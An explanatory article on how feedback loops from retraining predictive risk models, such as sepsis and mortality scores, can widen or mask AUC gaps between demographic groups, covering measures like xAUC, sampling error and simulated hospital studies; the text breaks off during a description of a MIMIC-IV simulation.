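# How repeated retraining changes the gap in AUC between demographic groups

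## Retraining, AUC and how a model changes its own training data

Hospitals, lenders and employers use predictive models to help decide whom to treat, fund or hire, and periodically retrain them on newer records. The earlier model influenced some of those records, because its predictions affected who got a test, a treatment or a loan. Over several retrainings, this loop can change how well the model ranks people in one demographic group compared with another. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and the difference between two groups' AUCs is the AUC gap.

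### Risk scores and rounds

A risk score is a number that a model assigns to a person to estimate how likely an outcome is. In a hospital, the model computes the score from features such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, using a rule fitted to past patients whose outcomes were recorded. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict the health trajectories or risks of their inpatients.

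Many of these scores concern sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, gives each emergency or hospitalised patient a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. A score above the hospital's threshold alerts staff. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

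Developers retrain models because patients and medical practice change. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of retraining in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. They used records of 409,307 visits to a children's emergency department in Perth, Australia, to simulate a model predicting admissions over time. The model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 without retraining, but only from 0.851 to 0.838 with weekly retraining.

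One cycle of deploying a model, collecting new data and retraining is a round. In a hospital it runs as follows:

1. The hospital deploys a model, and staff see its scores.
2. Staff act on the scores by ordering tests, starting antibiotics or watching some patients more closely.
3. The hospital records what happened to each patient.
4. Developers fit a new model to the updated records and put it in the old one's place, which starts the next round.

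Something similar happened with the Epic model. All four health systems had used its first version for live alerts before switching to the second, and each launched a copy of the second version fine-tuned on its own historical records. Any of those records from the period of live alerts are model-influenced data, meaning that their labels, features or presence in the dataset depend on an earlier model's predictions.

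### Counting pairs

Suppose a sepsis score ranks ten patients from group A and ten from group B separately, from highest risk to lowest. In each group, three patients have sepsis (the positives, marked +) and seven do not (the negatives, marked −).

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| Group B | + | − | + | − | − | + | − | − | − | − |

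AUC is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the model scores the positive case higher. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this equals the probability that the model correctly tells a random person with the event from a random person without it. A value of 0.5 means the model ranks cases no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

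Each list here contains 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. In group A, the positives at ranks 1 and 2 stand above all seven negatives, and the positive at rank 4 stands above six of them:

AUC(A) = (7 + 7 + 6) / 21 = 20/21 ≈ 0.95

In group B, the positive at rank 1 stands above all seven negatives, the one at rank 3 above six and the one at rank 6 above only four:

AUC(B) = (7 + 6 + 4) / 21 = 17/21 ≈ 0.81

The AUC gap is the AUC within one group minus the AUC within another at a given round, here 0.95 − 0.81 = 0.14. Some papers, such as *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022), use the absolute difference. Keeping the sign is useful over many rounds of retraining, because without it a gap that went from 0.14 to −0.14 would look unchanged even though the other group now had the higher AUC.

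With so few patients, swapping one positive with the negative ranked next to it changes the AUC by 1/21, or about 0.05. Gaps between groups in real hospital models are often no larger than that. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) tested a score that predicts transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours on almost 1.8 million admissions. The AUC was 0.844 for women and 0.824 for men. It ranged from 0.814 to 0.862 across racial groups and from 0.822 to 0.861 across age groups. It varied more across the three health systems, from 0.807 to 0.872. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reported a gap of 0.011 between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUC, and a gap of 0.030 between insurance types. A gap of 0.14 would be alarming in practice, and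 a feedback loop that added 0.02 per round would matter a good deal.

### What a lower AUC costs

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the estimates for even women at extremely high risk would fall below the level at which doctors advise advanced surgery. In the Perth simulation, retraining every three years gave the same average AUC as retraining every week, 0.843, but the error in the forecast of daily bed demand averaged 5.9 beds with three-yearly retraining and 2.6 with weekly retraining.

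AUC also does not depend on the decision threshold, the score above which staff act, but the model affects patients only through a threshold. Suppose the hospital flags the top four people in each list. In group A, this catches all three septic patients and raises one false alarm among the seven patients without sepsis. The false positive rate, which is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, is 1/7, or 0.14. In group B, flagging four people catches two of the three septic patients and raises two false alarms, a false positive rate of 2/7, or 0.29. To catch the third septic patient in group B, the hospital would have to flag six people, which would raise the false positive rate to 3/7, or 0.43.

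To detect a given septic patient, the hospital must accept some false positive rate within that patient's group. The average of these rates over a group's septic patients is exactly 1 minus the group's AUC. In group A the rates are 0, 0 and 1/7, which average 0.05. In group B they are 0, 1/7 and 3/7, which average 0.19. When a group's AUC is lower, the hospital must therefore accept a higher false positive rate on average to detect the group's septic patients, or leave more of them undetected.

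Missed cases and false alarms both do harm. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, cites an average drop in survival of roughly 7.6% for each hour that effective antimicrobial treatment is delayed in septic shock. False alarms lead to unnecessary antibiotics and blood draws, and they wear down staff, who then start to override genuine alerts.

The AUC gap of 0.14 is an average over all thresholds, but a hospital uses only one. If the hospital flagged only the top three patients in each list, it would catch two septic patients and raise one false alarm in each group, and the gap would have no visible effect. It could also lower the threshold for group B alone, which would change that group's false positive rate but not its AUC. A widening gap in false positive rates therefore doesn't show that the AUC gap widened.

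The AUC gap also doesn't show whether a model ranks one group too low relative to the other, because each group's AUC compares members of that group only with each other. A hospital usually works from one list that includes both groups. If the model lowered every score in group B by 20 points, both AUCs would stay the same, but septic patients in group B would rank below healthier patients in group A. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced a companion measure, the xAUC, which compares positives from one group with negatives from the other.

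Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, compared two ways of updating a model that predicts hospital admission. One retrained the model on its old inputs, and the other also added laboratory results, which only some patients had. The model with laboratory results caught more admitted patients overall. But among admitted patients without those results, only 4.2% were in the 20% of patients the model ranked highest, compared with 18.8% after plain retraining. The groups here differ in available data rather than demography, and the figures are shares of admitted patients caught rather than AUCs. Still, they show that an update can improve a model on average while dropping many sick patients in one group from an alert list.

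### How the model gets into its own data

In a feedback loop, a model's predictions alter the data used to train its successor. Drift is change in the data over time that the model did not cause, such as the ageing of a population. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, class drift as exogenous and the shifts that a deployed model produces as endogenous.

The model can most directly alter the recorded label, which is the outcome written in the data. The true label is the outcome that staff would have observed had the model not intervened. The two can differ even when everyone keeps careful records. For example, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if the patient had signs of organ dysfunction along with a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If nobody ordered a culture, the patient could not count as a case, however ill.

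There are three routes by which a model alters its successor's data.

**A model changes recorded labels** by prompting actions that alter the outcome. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure stays up, and the hospital records a negative for a patient who would have been positive without treatment. A successor trained on such records will tend to underestimate the risk of similar patients. Balcarcel and colleagues call the resulting change "model drift", although the model itself causes it.

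**The model affects whose outcomes become known.** A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them loans. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and sorts feedback loops by the part of the decision process that the decision feeds back into. Outcomes known only for people whom the model or its users accepted, tested or investigated are called selective labels. In hospitals, missing labels often become wrong ones because, as Chang and colleagues point out, researchers commonly record untested patients as negative. If one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk, a model trained on the results may underestimate that group's risk, and staff who follow the model will continue to test the group too little.

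The two lists of ten show how this can change the measured gap. Suppose that doctors on their own would have tested all twenty patients, but with the model in use they test only the top four in each list. In group A, all three septic patients are tested, and the recorded labels are correct. In group B, the septic patient at rank 6 is not tested, so the hospital misses the case and records it as a negative. Group B now has two recorded positives, at ranks 1 and 3, and eight recorded negatives. The model orders 15 of the 16 pairs of one positive and one negative correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.94 on recorded labels. The AUC gap appears to fall from 0.14 to 0.01, although the model's ranking has not improved.

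**A model changes how much data each group supplies** when people it serves badly stop using it or never start. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition products, which work less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using a product, its developer collects recordings mostly from native speakers, and the next version may be even less accurate for non-native speakers.

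One organisation can cause several of these at once. A lender that charges higher interest to applicants with high risk scores makes them more likely to default, which changes the recorded labels. It also gets no labels for the applicants it rejects.

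## Measuring how the AUC gap changes from round to round

To tell whether a feedback loop widens the AUC gap, developers have to compute each group's AUC at every round and compare the results. They can do this in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Most published studies of feedback loops track error rates, selection rates or a group's share of the data, so the AUC measures below come mainly from research on model updating and fairness audits.

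### Five measures

The notation here adapts that of Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, a study of diabetes prediction. AUC(A, t) is the AUC within group A at round t, and AUC(B, t) is the AUC within group B at the same round. From these two numbers follow:

- the signed gap, G(t) = AUC(A, t) − AUC(B, t)
- the absolute gap, |G(t)|
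- the change per round, G(t) − G(t − 1)
- the amplification ratio between an earlier round s and a later round t, |G(t)| / |G(s)|
- the excess over the no-feedback baseline, G(t) − G₀(t), where G₀(t) is the gap at round t when developers run the same retraining on data that the model did not influence

The table applies them to an invented model over three retrainings. The amplification ratio compares each round with round 0.

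| Round | AUC, group A | AUC, group B | Signed gap | Absolute gap | Change per round | Amplification ratio | Baseline gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.07 |

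At round 2 the gap is back to 0.05, but only because group A's AUC fell. Group B's AUC has not improved, and the model now ranks both groups worse than it did at the start. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) found a similar pattern in real data. It tested ways to reduce racial gaps in the false positive rates of models for patients in treatment for opioid addiction, and in some cases the gap narrowed while the false positive rate got worse in both groups. The study adjusted models once and did not measure AUC, but any difference between two groups can shrink this way.

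The overall AUC can rise or hold steady while a small group's AUC falls, because gains in a large group can mask the loss. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) pairs the AUC gap with a limit on how far the overall AUC may fall, but leaves a limit for each group to future work. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care records, every addition of training data raised the overall AUC at one test hospital but lowered performance for Black patients. Developers therefore need to report each group's AUC alongside the gap.

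At round 3 the groups have changed places, which neither the absolute gap nor the amplification ratio reveals.

The amplification ratio also depends heavily on the initial gap. A gap that grows from 0.01 to 0.03 has a ratio of 3, while one that grows from 0.10 to 0.15 has a ratio of only 1.5, even though it increased by 0.05 rather than 0.02. When the initial gap is close to zero, a tiny change can produce a very large ratio.

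The AUC gap can grow even when the model gets no worse for either group. *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (2021) tracks a bias measure based on the ratio of two groups' AUCs over successive rounds. In each round the developer acquires another feature for the model, so there is no feedback loop. The procedure chooses features that help the group with the lower AUC, and neither group's AUC falls, but the bias can still grow if a new feature happens to help the other group more. To prevent this, the developer can add noise to the feature for the group with the higher AUC, which reduces that group's gain without pushing its AUC below the previous round's level.

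The baseline column matters most at round 2, where the gap is the same as at round 0. Without feedback, the gap would have fallen to 0.02, so feedback accounts for the remaining 0.03. At round 3 the excess is −0.07, meaning that feedback has moved the gap by 0.07 in group B's favour. Whether feedback made the groups more unequal depends only on the difference between the absolute gaps, which at round 3 is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03.

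A hospital that uses its model on every patient has no such baseline, but it can more easily keep a frozen copy of its first model and run it alongside the updated one. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare the two models on the same patients in each period. They subtract the frozen model's absolute gap from the updated model's and average the differences over all periods, separately for true positive rates and false positive rates. The same calculation works for AUC. It measures the effect of updating, which differs from the effect of feedback because the deployed model may have influenced both the records used for retraining and those used for the test. Ceross and Zhu note that estimating the effects of deployment takes further assumptions when a model's decisions alter later outcomes. Their average can also conceal a trend, since a narrower gap in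 early periods can cancel out a wider one later.

With more than two groups, the gap is usually measured as the highest group AUC minus the lowest. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (2023) defined this measure for models that predict student dropout, and *RISED* (2026) uses it to evaluate medical models before deployment. The measure cannot be negative, and the groups with the highest and lowest AUCs may change from round to round. A gap that stays at 0.05 could therefore mean that the same group has the lowest AUC every round, or that a different group does each time.

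### What moves the gap

Retraining can change every score in a group without changing the AUC gap, as long as the order within the group stays the same. Suppose a hospital misses half of the septic patients in group B at random and records them as negatives. The recorded risk is then half the true risk for every patient in the group. A model retrained on these records that learned this pattern perfectly would halve all of group B's scores but rank its patients in the same order. The AUC gap measured against true labels would not change, even though far fewer septic patients in group B would reach the alert threshold.

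A retraining loop can change the AUC gap only if it changes how patients are ranked within a group. This could happen if the hospital mainly missed patients with one set of symptoms, because the next model would then learn to rank those patients too low.

A shared model can also re-rank patients when its feature weights change. For example, a model might score patients by a weighted sum of two features. On a plot of those features, the weights define a direction, and patients further along it get higher scores. Suppose the positives and negatives in each group form two round clouds, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with their centres d apart. The direction that gives a group the highest AUC runs from the centre of its negatives to the centre of its positives.

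If the model's direction is θ degrees away from the best one, the average scores of positives and negatives are only d·cos θ apart. The score of a random positive minus the score of a random negative then has a normal distribution with mean d·cos θ and variance 2. AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(d·cos θ / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The formula is a special case of one that Kallus and Zhou derive for normally distributed scores in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*.

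Suppose d is 1.5 in both groups and the groups' best directions are 60 degrees apart, perhaps because fever is the better sign of sepsis in one group and low blood pressure in the other. A model with one set of weights for everyone has to use a direction between the two.

| Degrees from A's best direction | Degrees from B's best direction | AUC, group A | AUC, group B | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
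| 30 | 30 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.852 | 0.752 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.856 | 0.702 | 0.154 |

If retraining moves the shared direction from 20 degrees to 10 degrees off group A's best direction, the gap doubles from about 0.05 to about 0.10. Group A's AUC rises by only 0.01, while group B's falls by 0.04. The cosine barely changes near zero degrees, so group A has little left to gain, but it falls more steeply at the larger angles that apply to group B.

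If 90% of patients belong to group A, the average of the two AUCs, weighted by group size, rises by about 0.006, so a developer could easily mistake the change for progress. A model with separate weights for each group could reach an AUC of 0.856 in both, so the gap here comes entirely from using the same weights for both groups.

### Misranking between groups

The halved scores in group B harmed its patients without changing the AUC gap. Kallus and Zhou designed the xAUC to detect this kind of harm. It takes two values for each pair of groups:

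xAUC(A, B) = the probability that a positive from A scores above a negative from B

xAUC(B, A) = the probability that a positive from B scores above a negative from A

The row at 20 degrees shows how the difference between the two xAUCs can change while the AUC gap stays the same. Suppose negatives in both groups have the same average score, so that xAUC(A, B) is 0.84 and xAUC(B, A) is 0.79, the same as the within-group AUCs. If retraining lowers every score in group B by half a standard deviation, the AUC gap remains 0.05. But xAUC(A, B) rises to 0.91 and xAUC(B, A) falls to 0.68, so the difference between them grows from 0.05 to 0.23.

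Kallus and Zhou found a real example in data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. After the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's error rates differed by race, its developer defended it partly by arguing that each racial group had a similar AUC. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on records of 6,167 defendants, with higher scores for people less likely to reoffend. The AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for White defendants, a small gap that appears to favour Black defendants. Comparisons between the races favoured White defendants. A White defendant who did not reoffend scored above a Black defendant who committed another violent offence 81.3% of the time, compared with only 60.4% when the races were swapped.

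This can be corrected without changing the AUC gap. Kallus and Zhou rescaled the disadvantaged group's scores, keeping their order, until the two xAUCs were nearly equal, at 0.724 and 0.716. The overall AUC, calculated across all defendants, fell from 0.743 to 0.730.

The overall AUC is a weighted average of the two within-group AUCs and the two xAUCs. The weights depend on each group's share of the positives and of the negatives. The overall AUC can rise even if the model gets worse at ranking people within both groups, as long as it improves enough at ranking people from different groups against each other. It can also change because one group supplies more of the cases than before.

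The number of xAUCs grows quickly with the number of groups. Five groups have 20 xAUCs, in addition to five within-group AUCs. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single figure per group, the group-level AUC. It is calculated over every pair of one positive and one negative in which at least one person belongs to the group.

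Wang and colleagues calculated within-group and group-level AUCs for PREVENT, a set of equations for predicting heart disease and stroke, using the records of 166,088 US patients. Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients had almost identical within-group AUCs, at 0.781 and 0.777, but their group-level AUCs were 0.710 and 0.785. Asian patients had a within-group AUC of 0.785, slightly higher than that of Black and White patients, but the lowest group-level AUC of the three, at 0.710 compared with 0.790 for Black patients and 0.789 for White patients. Patients with public insurance showed the opposite pattern, with a within-group AUC of 0.676 and a group-level AUC of 0.825.

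Because the group-level AUC includes people from outside the group, one group's figure can change between rounds when retraining alters only another group's scores. The within-group AUC and the xAUCs make it easier to locate the change.

### Choosing the patients to test on

Developers can test each new model on the next batch of patients or on a fixed hold-out set of patients whom they never use for training. Bilionis and colleagues did both. For the hold-out test, they set aside 10% of patients, scored them with each round's model, and repeated the procedure with different random selections.

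Testing on the next batch measures how the model performs on the people it currently serves, but those people change between rounds, and the AUC depends on who they are as well as on the model. A mixture of very healthy and very sick patients is easier to rank than a group in which everyone has a similar risk. In the two-feature example, suppose that the positives and negatives in group B happen to be 1.8 apart in the next batch instead of 1.5. With the model unchanged, still 20 degrees from group A's best direction, group B's AUC rises from 0.79 to 0.84 and the gap almost disappears.

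Differences in patient mix can also account for much of the AUC gap at a single round. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examined two models that predict opioid-related outcomes. Both had a higher AUC for Black patients than for White patients, though the difference was statistically significant for only one. The Black patients varied more than the White patients in predicted risk and other illnesses. When the researchers selected White patients with a similar spread of characteristics, the AUC for White patients rose to about the same level. The researchers concluded that patient mix explained much of the gap, but they could not fully separate its effect from the model's.

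A fixed hold-out set removes this problem, since any change in the gap must come from the model. But the set goes out of date. After several years, a model may rank the hold-out patients badly because medical practice has changed, while ranking current patients well. And if developers repeatedly use the same set to choose between models, they will gradually select models that suit those particular patients.

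Feedback adds another problem, because the model may have changed the labels recorded in the next batch, as in the earlier example where untested patients made the gap seem to close. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* found AUC misleading for comparing deployed models when there are feedback loops. A hold-out set is free of this influence only if its records predate the first deployment. Keeping later records out of training does not remove the influence.

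Statistical methods can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) compares risk scores with estimates of the outcomes patients would have had without treatment. These estimates combine a model of outcomes in untreated patients with a model of who receives treatment, and they are reliable in large samples if either model is correct. The paper applies this method mainly to calibration, and also to true positive rates and precision. To use it for AUC over several rounds, developers would need good enough records of why patients were treated to support one of those models at every round.

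### Sampling error

Any measured AUC is an estimate from a limited number of patients. Its standard error describes how far the estimate typically falls from the value that an unlimited number of similar patients would give. A common approximation, the Hanley–McNeil formula, calculates the standard error (SE) from the AUC and the numbers of positives (n₁) and negatives (n₀):

SE² = [AUC(1 − AUC) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − AUC²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − AUC²)] / (n₁n₀)

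where Q₁ = AUC / (2 − AUC) and Q₂ = 2AUC² / (1 + AUC).

With 50 positives, 450 negatives and an AUC of 0.76, the standard error is about 0.04, nearly all of it due to the small number of positives. Doubling the negatives to 900 barely reduces it, while doubling the positives to 100 brings it down to 0.03. A hospital with thousands of patients may therefore still have a very imprecise AUC estimate for a group in which the outcome is rare.

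The gap is less certain than either AUC because it contains the errors of both. If each group has 50 positives and 450 negatives, and each AUC has a standard error of 0.04, the standard error of the gap is 0.04 × √2, or about 0.06, and a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.11 to either side of the estimate. A measured gap of 0.05 could easily arise between two groups with identical true AUCs. For 1,000 German credit applicants, Kallus and Zhou reported an AUC of 0.726 (standard error 0.049) for those under 25 and 0.788 (standard error 0.029) for older applicants. The gap of 0.062 was hardly larger than its standard error of about 0.057.

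The change in the gap from one round to the next is even more uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.08 if both rounds use new patients. At this sample size, a loop that added 0.02 to the gap each round would be indistinguishable from chance. The hospital would need about 32,000 patients from each group in each round, with the same share of positives, for a change of that size to fall just outside the range expected by chance.

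Testing the old and new models on the same patients makes the change easier to detect, because the two models tend to perform poorly on the same patients and part of the error in the comparison cancels out. Even then, results for very small groups can be unreliable. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) simulated comparisons of two models' AUCs within one group of patients. In groups of 25 with no true difference between the models, the procedure falsely detected one 60.6% of the time. The standard approximation had predicted 29.2%, and it became reasonably accurate only at around 200 patients. The paper also analysed a real test set of 50,650 intensive care admissions. Only 57 of its 156 subgroups were large enough for an adequate test, and none of those 57 was defined by three characteristics.

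The AUC may be undefined in the smallest groups, because a group without any positives or without any negatives has no pairs to compare. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* leaves the value blank in such cases. Over many rounds, these blanks will tend to fall in the smallest groups, where developers already have the least information.

Random error also makes absolute gaps too large on average. If two groups have the same true AUC, positive and negative errors in the signed gap cancel out over many samples, but taking the absolute value makes them all positive. With 50 positive cases and 450 negative cases per group, the absolute gap would average about 0.046 even if the true gap were zero. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) calls this effect "folding" and notes that, for measures of calibration, it tends to be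 larger in smaller groups.

A feedback loop that reduces one group's data can therefore appear to widen the gap even when the model has not changed. If group B shrinks to 25 positives and 225 negatives, the average absolute gap rises from 0.046 to 0.056, an amplification ratio of about 1.2 caused entirely by the smaller sample. The error grows further when the gap is measured as the highest AUC minus the lowest among several groups. With five groups of 500 patients and identical true AUCs, the measured gap would average about 0.09.

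Ceross and Zhu show that this bias can also distort comparisons between models. In one of their examples, the frozen model has no gap in true positive rates and the updated model has a gap of 5 percentage points. With 500 observations in one group and 2,000 in the other, error inflates the frozen model's absolute gap by an average of 1.99 points but the updated model's by only 0.04. The estimated increase therefore averages 3.05 points instead of 5. Combining ten periods cuts the random variation by about two thirds, but the average estimate stays at 3.05, so an auditor who added more rounds of the same size would get a more precise estimate with the same bias.

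The bias can lead to the wrong conclusion. In one simulated audit, the estimated gap fell by 1.9 points after updating, although the true gap had risen by 2.1. Two of the three methods that Ceross and Zhu used to calculate confidence intervals indicated that disparity had decreased. Using signed gaps for the estimate avoids the inflation, and developers can still report the absolute gap as a description.

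### A sudden peak in an intensive care unit

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedLog, a system that records each use of a medical AI model with its inputs, its output and, where possible, the patient's outcome. One trial, at the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland, illustrates these problems. It followed BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive care unit. Over 114 days, MedLog collected 223,840 records from 212 patients, 148 men and 64 women.

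Over the whole trial, the AUC for circulatory failure was 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women. For respiratory failure, it was 0.89 for men and 0.87 for women. Noori and colleagues also calculated the gap between the sexes in consecutive 18-day periods. For circulatory failure, the gap peaked at 0.311 in early February, about five times the gap over the whole trial.

Noori and colleagues used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to judge whether the gap had really shifted. A CUSUM adds up departures from the expected level over time, so a small but persistent change eventually triggers a warning, while an isolated one usually fades. The CUSUM peaked at 0.231, just above the warning threshold of 0.225, and then declined. They concluded that the peak probably reflected the small number of patients in individual periods.

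A rough calculation suggests that the peak gap of 0.311 could be due to chance. The trial included 64 women over 114 days, so each of the roughly six periods would include about ten on average. Slightly more than half of all patients developed circulatory failure, so about five of the ten would be positives. If each patient counted once, the standard error would be about 0.15 for the women's AUC and about 0.16 for the gap between the sexes. A gap of 0.311 is then only one and a half standard errors above the overall gap of 0.06. With six periods and two outcomes, one such peak by chance would not be surprising. The trial had about a thousand records per patient, but repeated scores for the same person are closely related and add much less information than new patients would.

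BEACON may still work less well for women than for men. Women had a lower AUC over the whole trial, and 64 women are too few to tell whether the difference is real. A hospital could reduce the noise by using longer periods, but it would then take longer to notice a real change. It also has to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate. Roy and colleagues applied a CUSUM to gaps in error rates, and they report both how long it takes to detect a real shift and how long it runs on average before raising a false alarm. They describe their work as an initial probe rather than a validated method for clinical monitoring.

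The Bern records also contain signs that the model may influence its own data. Doctors ordered a blood lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory failure alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or doctors may have noticed independently that the patients were getting worse. The difference matters for the AUC because the trial identified circulatory failure partly by a lactate level above 2 mmol/L. If alarms lead to more testing, the hospital will find more failures among the patients BEACON ranks as high risk, and the measured AUC may rise even if the ranking hasn't improved.

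## When predictions change the labels that are recorded

An alarm can prompt a blood test, which changes what a hospital finds out about a patient, but it can also change what happens to the patient. If staff act on a prediction before the outcome is due, they may cause or prevent that outcome, and the recorded label then differs from the true one. Every patient still gets a label, unlike a rejected loan applicant.

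### False alarms that come true

Balcarcel and colleagues give an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and often causes complications, so a hospital might offer it only to patients with a predicted chance of survival of at least 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant. Under the hospital's rule, the patient goes without ECMO and dies, and the same happens to similar patients until 2025. Developers then retrain the model on the new records, in which none of these patients survived, and it now predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

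Some of those patients would have lived with ECMO. For them the prediction of death was a false positive, but the hospital's records show it as correct. The new model has no recent examples of such patients on ECMO, so it cannot learn that the old model was wrong, even if the treatment has since improved.

A correct alarm can have the opposite effect. In the earlier blood pressure example, staff treat a patient who was about to deteriorate, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the alarm looks false. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore seem the least accurate. If a new model trained on these records scores similar patients too low to trigger alarms, staff may stop treating them, and the bad outcomes could return.

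The number of labels that change this way depends on how much an alert raises the chance of treatment and how often the treatment prevents the outcome. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* varies these two quantities separately. If alerts raise the chance of treatment by 50 percentage points and the treatment works 40% of the time, 20% of correct alerts will be recorded as negatives.

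### Recorded AUC in the two lists

The two lists of ten patients show how each kind of change affects the measured gap. Suppose now that the score predicts death, + marks patients who would die under the hospital's usual care, and the hospital flags the top four patients in each list.

First, suppose staff give every flagged patient only palliative care, which relieves symptoms without treating the illness, and all of them die. In group A, the false alarm at rank 3 becomes a recorded positive. All four recorded positives now rank above the six recorded negatives, so the recorded AUC is 24/24, or 1.00. In group B, the false alarms at ranks 2 and 4 become recorded positives. The group now has five recorded positives, at ranks 1 to 4 and rank 6, and five recorded negatives. Only one of the 25 positive-negative pairs is in the wrong order, so the recorded AUC is 24/25, or 0.96.

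Suppose instead that staff give the flagged patients extra treatment, and that it saves only the patient at the top of each list. The hospital records that patient as a negative, so each list now has a negative ranked above every positive.

| Labels used | AUC, group A | AUC, group B | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 | 17/21 ≈ 0.81 | 0.14 |
| False alarms recorded as deaths | 24/24 = 1.00 | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.04 |
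| Top patient saved in each list | 13/16 ≈ 0.81 | 10/16 ≈ 0.63 | 0.19 |

The model ranked the patients in the same order each time. When three patients died because of false alarms, both AUCs rose and the gap nearly closed. When staff saved two patients after correct alarms, both AUCs fell and the gap widened. If staff had saved every flagged patient who would otherwise have died, group A would have had no recorded positives and its AUC would have been undefined.

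### Two decades of intensive care, simulated

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020) was an early attempt to measure the false-alarm loop in clinical prediction. It used 31,269 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database that covers 1996 to 2019. The models were trained to predict death from 47 features, such as heart rate and laboratory results. About 10% of the patients died.

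The researchers simulated each round as follows:

1. The current model scores a new batch of patients and flags those above its threshold.
2. For each flagged patient who in fact survived, the simulation decides at random whether clinicians trusted the model. They do so with probability γ, the trust parameter.
3. If they did, the simulation changes the patient's label from survival to death. All other labels stay the same.
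4. The model is updated on the resulting labels.
5. The simulation resets the threshold so that the false positive rate, calculated on the original training data and the new batch together, returns to a target such as 20%.

Only wrong predictions of death change the recorded labels here. The researchers reasoned that a wrong prediction of survival leaves the label unchanged, because a patient who will die whatever the treatment still dies.

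In one experiment, they shuffled the stays to remove drift, then used 10% to train a logistic regression, 70% to update it and 20% to test it. Logistic regression scores patients by a weighted sum of their features. The false positive rate on the test patients started at 0.2 and rose with each update, while the AUC stayed flat.

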